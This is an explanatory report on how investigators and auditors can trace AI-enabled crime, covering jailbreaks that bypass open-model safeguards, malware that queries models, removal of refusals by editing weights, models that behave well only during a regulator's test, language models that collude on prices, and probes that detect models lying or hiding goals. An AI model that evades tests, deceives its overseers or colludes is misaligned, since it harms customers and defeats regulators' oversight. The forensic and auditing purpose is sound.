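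The safeguards that come with these models seldom prevent misuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its protections, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Simple techniques still bypassed those protections in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

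The gap in capability hardly matters for fraud, because a model from 2024 could already write a scammer's affectionate messages well.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

A developer that can't monitor a model after release can try to make it less useful to criminals beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage, and removed both for the open release.

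Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Both had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts at each. The version with the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

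The small effect is unsurprising because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot kept the ordinary programming tasks. Someone with the weights could also train the model on security material again. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open model from going beyond what closed models could already do. The comparison comes from Moonshot's own test, but it is useful because few developers have published one.

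### Criminal chatbots that run on ordinary providers

Providers can monitor some of the chatbots sold to criminals. Many products with names such as WormGPT are ordinary models with new instructions, although sellers advertise them as specially built. Simonovich (2025), a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got details of how two WormGPT chatbots on Telegram worked by prompting them. One appeared to use Grok, xAI's commercial model, and the other Mixtral, an open-weight model. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that supplied romance scammers with several companies' models, including Claude.

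If the seller relies on a provider, every customer's request passes through that provider's servers, often with the same hidden instructions attached. The provider can search for those instructions and cut off all the customers by closing the seller's account. The provider usually can't identify the customers, because only the seller knows who paid, but police may be able to identify them if they seize the seller's records.

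This fits Ciancaglini and Sancho's finding that ordinary criminals still relied mostly on commercial models at the end of 2025. The open models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the finding may not hold for long.

### Where investigators can look instead

When there is no provider to ask, investigators have to rely on evidence from other sources. Much of this evidence can prove the crime without showing whether AI was involved.

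| Trace | Who can look | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that contacts a model | The victim's security team, and the company that hosts the model | Which model the malware used, and sometimes whose account | Who released the malware |
| Generated code | Anyone with a copy | What the program does | Whether a person or a model wrote it |
| Cloned voice | The person called, if there is a recording; the phone company for call records | That the speech is probably synthetic | Who made it |
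| Forged document | The bank that received it, and the office named on it | That the office never issued it | How the forger made it |
| Payments | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police | Where the money went | Whether the offender used AI |
| Rented hardware | The hosting company, and police with a legal demand | Which account rented a machine, and when | What the model wrote, unless files remain |
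| Seized computer | Police examiners | Which models, prompts and outputs were stored | Who was at the keyboard |

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Most malware written with AI contains no trace of the model used. A few programs, however, query a model for instructions after they infect a computer.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, to generate commands for collecting documents and system information, which it then ran. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers rather than through a copy the attackers had installed, so a company could have seen the requests even though the model was open-weight.

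Malware that queries a language model has to carry its prompts with it, and usually an access key as well. Delamotte, Kamluk and Bernadett-Shapiro (2025), in *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, searched collections of suspicious files for both. They found a program, MalTerminal, that asked GPT-4 to write ransomware. The program used a web address that OpenAI took out of service in November 2023, so it was probably written before then. A provider can trace a key to an account, but the attacker may have stolen the key.

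If malware uses a privately run model, it contains no API key for investigators to trace, and no provider has records of its use. The security company ESET found an example in August 2025 and named it PromptLock. The malware used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, run through the Ollama program, to write scripts for searching and encrypting files. Researchers at New York University later said that PromptLock was their prototype, so it was not evidence of a crime, but it showed what defenders could look for. The model takes up more than ten gigabytes, which is hard to hide on a victim's computer. If the attacker keeps it on another machine, the malware has to connect to that machine, and the victim's network records may contain the address.

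Generated code without such a connection is much weaker evidence. Tidy comments and a uniform style may suggest a model, but millions of lawful programs now have them too. Antivirus companies also identify malware by comparing it with known samples, and AI makes new versions easy to produce. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. Defenders then have to watch for suspicious behaviour, such as reading every saved password, because a program's behaviour changes less than its code.

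### Romance scams and text detectors

Friendly messages may be the only trace a romance scam leaves. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the business and estimated that 87% of the work consisted of routine conversation that a model could take over. They also ran a small experiment in which volunteers exchanged messages with a human operator or an AI agent for a week without knowing which was which. The volunteers trusted the AI agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

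The researchers also ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. A likely reason is that such conversations contain nothing harmful for weeks. GAVEL's rules did well on romance scams, but only on conversations that a model had written for the test.

A bank or a dating site could try to detect AI-written text instead of the scam itself. Text detectors usually measure how predictable the words are to a language model, or learn the differences between human and generated text from examples. These detectors can exceed 99% accuracy in their makers' tests. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 of them on more than 6 million generated texts and found that an unfamiliar model, a change in how the model picked words or a few deliberate edits easily fooled them.

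Detectors can also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Those detectors are old, but predictable wording is still poor evidence of guilt, because anyone who writes simply may use it.

Detectors are more useful for estimating a trend than for judging a single message. Barracuda, an email security company, and university researchers analyzed malicious email that the company's products had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they could treat earlier messages as human-written and see how many the detector wrongly flagged. In *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the company estimated that by the end of the period AI wrote 51% of the spam, but only 14%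 of the messages that impersonated executives or suppliers to get payments. These figures don't identify who wrote any of the messages, and an AI-generated message is not in itself evidence of fraud.

A dating site has better evidence in its own records. One device that runs 200 profiles, or a profile that answers within seconds at every hour of the day, is suspicious whether a person or a model writes the messages.

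### Deepfake detectors on real cases

Detectors for fake video, audio and images have the same difficulty outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected material that people had posted on social media or submitted for checking during 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The best freely available detectors had done well on older research collections, but on this material their scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. On the scale used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a video detector that had scored 0.96 would score 0.48 after a 50% fall, no better than guessing.

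Commercial detectors did better, as did free ones that the researchers retrained on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. The older collections contained mostly faces swapped by a few known methods. The fakes in real cases came from newer generators, and social media sites had compressed many of the files. Compression removes the faint irregularities that detectors look for, and telephone lines do the same to a cloned voice. Both generators and detectors have improved since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

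The probability that a flagged recording is fake also depends on how likely it was to be fake before the test. Suppose a detector flags 90% of cloned voices and 10% of real ones, so that an alert multiplies the odds of a clone by nine. If a court considers a disputed recording equally likely to be cloned or real, an alert raises the probability of a clone to 90%. If a bank screens all its calls and 1 in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, an alert raises the probability to only about 0.09%. The bank would do better to call the customer back on a number it already has.

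To detect a forged passport, a bank can examine the photo for signs of AI, or it can ask the issuing authority whether the passport number exists and matches the name. The authority's answer settles whether the passport is genuine, however convincing it looks, but a bank may not have access to the authority's register.

### How watermarks work

Watermarks avoid guesswork by putting a hidden signal in the output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method for text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

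If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about γ*T* green ones. For a text with *G* green tokens, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token message with 130 green tokens scores (130 − 100) ÷ √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary messages of that length would contain that many green tokens. A 20-token message with the same proportion, 13 green tokens, scores only 1.3, and about one in eight ordinary messages of that length would contain at least that many. A watermark is therefore of little use for detecting a short scam message, and rewording a longer one weakens the signal.

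Google marks text, images, audio and video from its own models with a system called SynthID. A detected mark is good evidence that the content came from Google's models, but it doesn't show who requested the content or why.

Text from an open-weight model usually lacks the watermark. In this method, the watermark comes from the software that picks the tokens, not from the weights, and people who run a model themselves choose their own software. A missing watermark therefore doesn't suggest that a person wrote the text, and the watermark is most likely to be missing when there is no provider to ask.

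### Signed records of origin

Another approach is to attach a record of where a file came from. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator writes a record of what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and if somebody has changed the file since, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

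A valid record shows which device or company signed the file, but not that the scene is real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. Screenshots do not keep the record, and many websites strip it from uploaded pictures. Most genuine photographs still have none, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

Signed records are most useful when the recipient can require them. An insurer could require customers to photograph damage with an app that signs each picture, and would have a reason to question any claim without signed pictures. Signed records are less useful to a grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's voice, because she can't require callers to sign their audio.

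### Money and rented hardware

The best models are too large for most criminals to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory requires at least ten graphics processors with 141 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H200. Few gangs own such equipment, so most would have to rent it.

When an offender runs a private model on rented machines, the hosting company has an account, a payment and a record of connections. It normally doesn't read what its customers' models write, but it can tell police who rented the machine at a particular address. Offenders are often careless about hiding these addresses. According to Anthropic, one suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters group ran ten rented Amazon machines and exposed the address of one, along with the tokens for several Telegram bots. That suspect used Claude, but someone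 running a private model on rented machines could be exposed in the same way.

Offenders can leave fewer records by running a smaller model on their own computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the best models of the day within a year or less. That delay matters little for most fraud. Offenders still need a way to collect money, and payments are the most dependable trace because banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can follow them whether or not a model wrote the messages.

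### What a seized model can show

A seized computer can hold much of the information that a provider would have had. Programs that run models may save the conversations, and the disk may hold finished scam messages or fake pictures. If the disk is encrypted or the offender has deleted the files, the model may be one of the few things left to examine.

An examiner would start by comparing the digital fingerprint of the weights file with those of published models. If it matches one, the suspect downloaded that model and did not change the file. If not, the examiner can subtract the original model's weights from the seized ones and study the difference.

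The most common way of removing refusals leaves a very distinctive difference. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models. In each, they found one pattern of activations, *r*, that largely determined whether the model refused a harmful request. It is possible to stop a model from producing this pattern by changing each relevant table of weights *W* to

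*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*),

where *r* has length 1 and *r*ᵀ*W* measures how much of *r* each column of *W* contains.

For example, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8), a table's columns (2, 1) and (1, 3) contain 2 and 3 units of *r*. The change subtracts 2*r* = (1.2, 1.6) from the first column and 3*r* = (1.8, 2.4) from the second, so both differences are multiples of *r*. An examiner who finds that thousands of columns in a real model all changed in the same direction, across many layers, can be confident that somebody edited the model deliberately, because ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a pattern.

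Further training changes the weights in a less orderly way, but interpretability tools can still give an idea of what it taught. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the original model and the retrained one the same unrelated text and compared their activations. The differences in the first few tokens often revealed the subject of the extra training. When the researchers added the difference back to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text similar to the training material. If a seized model began to write messages from a fake bank when tested this way, investigators would have a valuable lead. The traces were much fainter when the training had included a wider mix of text, and nobody appears to have reported using the method in a criminal case.

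Neither method shows who changed the model. Thousands of edited models are available to download, so the examiner should also compare the seized file with those. Possessing an edited model doesn't prove a crime, since security researchers use them too.

An examiner also cannot learn from the weights how anyone used the model, because answering a prompt does not change them. But the examiner can test whether the seized model would be likely to write a message found on a victim's phone. If the disk also holds the prompt, the settings and the random number that the software started from, the model may reproduce the message word for word. That would connect the message to the files on the computer, but the police would still have to prove who was using the computer.

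## Offences built into a company's own model

The weights of a seized model can be important evidence when the offence lies in what the model computes, though they cannot show how its owner used it. A retailer's pricing model might keep prices high in step with a rival's, or a bank's trading model might manipulate a market. A model that has to pass a regulator's test might behave well only during the test. In such cases the company usually admits that it runs the model, so investigators know whom to question. They have to find out what the model does and what the people in charge knew about it.

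### How investigators caught Volkswagen

The best-documented case of cheating a regulator's test involves ordinary software. Regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a published schedule of speeds, so every manufacturer knows the test in advance. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured diesel cars on the road instead, and reported the next year that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company in September 2015. Some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

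The road tests exposed a discrepancy but not its cause. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), traced it to the engine-control software. They obtained copies from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts, who also traded the technical documents. One block of code, labelled an "acoustic condition" in the documents, checked whether the car might be undergoing a test by tracking the distance travelled since the start and comparing it with upper and lower limits for several known tests. If the limits for one test were 5 and 6 kilometres after ten minutes, a car that had covered 8 could not be following that test. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every known test, the software switched to settings that polluted more. Some versions from December 2014 also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, since a test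 on rollers requires no steering.

The researchers then wrote a program to search for such comparisons automatically. It analysed 924 versions of the software, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them. In 333 of those, at least one test profile was active. The program was not designed to find other tricks, such as the timer the researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X's software.

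A discrepancy is not always an offence. After the emissions scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to a University of Michigan article. Many manufacturers had not hidden their devices and claimed the devices were exempt. The law allows some exemptions, for example to protect a vehicle from damage.

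### Repeating the investigation on a neural network

Investigators can compare a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use without reading its code. The *VW defeat devices* page of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, gives a seven-step method for finding suspicious emission controls through vehicle tests alone. The same comparison works on a neural network. For example, spoofing is the illegal practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. Suppose a trading model places and cancels orders in this pattern in 2% of 1,000 market situations during an official test, but in 9% of 1,000 closely matched situations in live trading. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so unless the situations were badly matched, something in the system must be responding to the test.

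The mechanism is harder to find. Volkswagen's switch consisted of a few comparisons with fixed numbers, and the researchers could trace the result to the settings it changed. A neural network spreads its computation over billions of weights that it also uses for everything else, so there may be no single switch to find. An investigator could train a probe to recognise the test from the model's activations, but a successful probe would show only that the model distinguishes the test from ordinary use, which is expected and legal. The investigator would also have to suppress the pattern the probe found and run the test again. If the rate of suspicious orders rose from 2% to about 9%, that would be good evidence that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Even then, the model might have learned this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

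A model usually runs inside ordinary code and receives written instructions, both of which are as readable as Volkswagen's software. A company that wanted to cheat could put the switch in either, so investigators should look there before they examine the model's activations.

### Pricing programs that learn to punish

Pricing programs may fix prices without any built-in instruction to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market without instructing them to cooperate or giving them a way to communicate.

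In the basic version, two programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices charged. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price it could charge after each possible pair. An estimate *Q* stands for the total profit the program can expect in the long run, and after every period the program updated one of them:

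new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next period).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

In a market of 100 potential customers, the number who buy from the first firm at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

*q*₁ = 100 × exp(8 − 4*p*₁) ÷ (exp(8 − 4*p*₁) + exp(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1),

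where exp(*x*) means e raised to the power *x*. Each item costs $1 to supply. The table gives the prices and profits that follow from this formula. At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both firms would choose.

| Situation | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
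|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| The first firm undercuts | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Across a wide range of learning settings, the average was between 70% and 90%, or about $30 to $33 per firm in this market.

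The table also shows why a firm might not undercut its rival. It would gain $7 for one period, but if the rival retaliated and drove both firms to the competitive price, it would lose $12 for each period this lasted. The programs learned to retaliate in this way, charging less for a while after a price cut and then gradually returning to the old price.

The high prices depended on the threat of punishment. When the researchers set the programs to give much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the profit measure fell from over 80% to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a rival, also stayed close to the competitive level. This matters because economists call high prices collusion only if rivals sustain them through rewards and punishments.

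The experiment's weakness is that the programs learned very slowly. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a real company is unlikely to wait even a small fraction of that time.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each period, each copy received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written the period before. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a machine.

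The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In one set, they told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they reminded it that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the instruction about profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could write either set without thinking of price-fixing, so an investigator who searched the instructions for incriminating words would probably find none.

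Of 88,419 sentences in the models' written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's plans with a warning about price wars and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. The warning can therefore raise prices, but fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars, so other causes could explain much of the models' pricing.

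Fish and colleagues later got similar results with the newer GPT-5.2, and when the competing firms used different pricing programs. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market among themselves without communicating. Evidence from real markets is more limited. Fish and colleagues cite research in which companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but better estimates of what customers will pay could also raise markups.

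### What the law on pricing covers

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows a company to watch its rivals and decide on its own to keep its prices high. The models in these experiments made no agreement in the usual sense, so two companies that used them might harm customers without breaking the law.

Cases in which competitors share software are easier to bring. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, and the US government accused it of using private data from competing landlords to do so. Tenants also sued, alleging that RealPage and the landlords had conspired to inflate rents. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the settlement, puts the fund for tenants at $359,925,000. The companies that settled deny any wrongdoing, and the court did not decide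 who was right.

A federal court has approved the settlement, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), which quotes a legal expert saying it may not be the final word on such cases. RealPage has also settled with the federal government, but several states insist that their own claims survive, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's case.

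California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids anyone to use or distribute such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another business into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts suggesting that the businesses did not act independently. But plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement or coercion to win, so the law would probably not cover two retailers whose separate models learned to avoid price wars.

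### Whether opaque models defeat tests of intent and causation

Many offences require proof of intent, and many civil claims require proof of causation. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argued that opaque models undermine both tests. If a trading model learns by itself that placing and cancelling orders is profitable, its developers may have intended only to make money, and lawyers cannot question the model about its orders as they could a human trader. Causation often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, but developers may be unable to foresee what a model will learn. Bathaee therefore proposed a sliding scale, on which courts would require less proof of intent and causation when a model is opaque or works without supervision.

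Opacity is a real problem for offences such as spoofing, which the law defines by intent. But as Tschider points out in *Humans Outside the Loop*, people choose a model's data, design, training and tests. Courts can examine those choices even if nobody can explain the model's weights.

Negligence is one way to hold a company responsible, since it asks whether the company took reasonable care rather than what it intended. The pricing experiments are public, so a retailer that lets a language model set its prices can foresee the risk and should test for it. It may still be hard to decide which company was careless. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, considers the main difficulty to be that many people contribute to the harm. In the Volkswagen case, for example, Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the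 control units, had created the defeat device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. Negligence also usually leads to compensation rather than a conviction, and it does not turn independent pricing into an agreement.

Duties to disclose and keep records can reduce the need to prove intent. US rules require carmakers to list every device that alters emission controls, state the conditions it senses and justify it (ICCT, 2016). A regulator can then penalise a company for omitting a device, without proving why the company installed it. A similar rule for pricing or trading models could require companies to keep each version of the model, its instructions, its training goals and any test results. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, notes that court orders can overcome trade secrecy and experts can help with complexity, but that some systems may need new kinds of explanation. He adds that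 machines should perhaps not make certain decisions at all.

With such records, a court can infer intent from design choices. Volkswagen's limits closely followed the official tests, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for software to check whether a car is following one. If a retailer tried two sets of instructions in a simulation, saw that one led to near-monopoly prices and chose it for that reason, its test results and emails would be better evidence of intent than the model's activations. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

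Causation may even be easier to test with a model than with a person, because nobody can rerun a person's decision. Fish and colleagues could return to an earlier point, change one sentence and see whether the price changed. An expert witness could do the same with a company's pricing model if the company had saved the right version and the data it received.

### A probe for a dishonest trader

Deception is often a sign of guilt in people, so a tool that detects it inside a model might seem to supply the missing evidence of intent. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested such a tool in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. In one test, a language model plays a stock trader who acts on a confidential tip and then hides this from a manager.

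The researchers gave the model simple factual statements, with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The training data did not include trading, but *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe scored above 0.96, close to perfect, on tests that included insider trading.

The published detection rate was at least 96%, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not set the threshold the way the study described. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction could have a larger or smaller effect on the insider-trading task.

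The false positive rate also depends on the material. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this kind sometimes flag fiction, role-play and honest answers. In their own tests on a smaller model, the same type of probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) helps explain why such probes fail. The researchers trained a probe for a small model on lies told in role-play, then tested it on two sets of insider-trading examples, where it scored 0.874 and 0.706. Probes trained directly on the trading examples scored above 0.93 on both sets, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the first probe had relied partly on cues specific to role-play. The researchers then had a language model write readable descriptions of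 100 patterns in the activations, and used these to select the 19 patterns that seemed most likely to apply to other kinds of deception. A probe that used only those 19 raised the weaker score from 0.706 to 0.881.

Labelled features from a sparse autoencoder have been less dependable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features labelled as deception failed to reveal clear cases of strategic lying, although other features showed some clear patterns in insider-trading prompts.

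A company could train its model to lie, and those lies would be harder to detect than lies a model tells because it was instructed to. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that had hidden habits and denied them when asked. The 2025 type of probe achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. A system that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the habit.

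Newer probes are much better at this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 163,000 examples. They then compared two models that denied having a hidden goal, one honestly and the other lying. Both gave the same denial, so nobody could have told them apart by reading the text. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

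### What a model's lie proves about its owner

Suppose investigators ran such a probe on a real bank's trading model and it flagged the model's explanation of a profitable trade. The alert would give them a reason to examine the trade, and it might show that the model had computed something inconsistent with its explanation. It would not show that the trade was illegal, because a model can also give a deceptive explanation of a lawful trade, or that anyone at the bank knew about the deception. The bank might have trained the model on false reports, or nobody there might have expected the deception. Investigators could use the training data and staff messages, but not the probe's score, to distinguish between these possibilities.

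In the simulated task, the confidential tip is in the text the model receives. If a real bank's log showed the tip arriving a minute before the trade, the log would be stronger evidence than a probe's score and easier for a jury to understand. A probe would be more useful if the log were missing or the model had learned the information in training. A probe would be of little use in a pricing case, because a model can keep prices high without lying to anyone. The models that Fish and colleagues studied openly wrote that they aimed to avoid price wars.

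A company may also defend itself by explaining what its model did, for example by saying that the model raised prices because costs had gone up. A court should have an independent expert test that explanation on the saved model. If the explanation is right, the model should lower its prices when the expert reduces the costs and leaves the competitor's prices alone. If the model responds mainly to the competitor's prices, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The test is fair only if the company cannot retrain or delete the model once it learns of the investigation.

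## Auditing whether detection works

In its September 2026 case studies, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. This could mean that the models' safeguards kept attackers away or that the detectors missed them. An outside auditor can help determine which by testing the detectors on cases the auditor already knows to be malicious or harmless.

Audits of whether detection works are rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of leading AI companies up to December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, and few examined safeguards or monitoring. To audit detection, an outsider has to define which misuse the audit covers, obtain access, plant authorised test cases, sample unflagged traffic, check how staff respond to alerts, and repeat the work when the model changes.

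### Defining the misuse in scope

The auditor first needs a claim that a test could prove wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn each rule in their usage policies into a requirement. For example, a ban on malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out, ideally with a statement of which offenders the developer has in mind. For detection, an auditor could test a requirement to flag 90% of romance-scam accounts within seven days of their first scam message.

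The guidance then asks developers to list their safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep offenders off the service, and others maintain these protections over time. It also asks developers to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, have outsiders collect or assess it, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, developers should write a justification that outsiders can review.

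An audit should cover every product that criminals could use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier one. A provider might monitor its chat app closely but apply weaker checks to a version it customised for a large client.

### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
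|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the service answer a planted request? Does it ban the test account? | Which safeguard worked, and whether a silent detector raised an alert |
| Logs and detectors | Which detector flagged each case, and with what score? What did the detectors miss in real traffic? | Whether the logs are complete |
| Weights and activations | Does a probe work on unfamiliar wording? Which inputs would defeat it? | Whether the provider runs the same probe on live traffic |
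| Staff and documents | Who set the threshold, and why? Which products have no monitoring? | Whether practice matches what staff say |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a service's filters separately from its model. If the service refuses to write ransomware, for example, the model may have refused by itself, and the classifier that should catch a jailbroken reply may not work at all. The paper also argues that a limited number of queries can reveal failures but cannot prove there are none. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

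*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least output-only access. Tests that use only outputs are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access and show how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage depends on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. Auditing detection poses a further problem because many detectors work silently. If a provider logs a session for later review, the customer gets the same reply as if nothing had been detected, so an auditor who sees only outputs would count a successful detection as a miss.

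How much more access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model, the number of queries they could make and their size. When the task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, more queries helped much more than access to the model's internal layers. When the task was to recognise that a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input, access to the internal layers mattered most, and networks given only the outputs scored 0.50, no better than chance.

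A detector's miss rate is also an average, so an auditor who wants to measure it should probably ask for more test cases before asking for the weights. An auditor who suspects the provider of faking results has a better reason to ask for internal access. Both experiments used very small models with five inputs, so their results are only a rough guide to a commercial system.

Goyal and colleagues used four large language models for the third task, detecting lies. Activations from the layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With those activations, 100 examples gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 examples without them. Even with full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lies absent from the training data. An auditor who tests a probe only on familiar frauds could similarly overestimate how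 well it detects new ones.

A detector's weights also let the auditor calculate how each small change to an input would alter its score, and so search systematically for requests it misses. Documents and interviews can explain what the auditor finds. For example, a detector may miss many cases because it is weak, or because managers raised its threshold when reviewers could not keep up.

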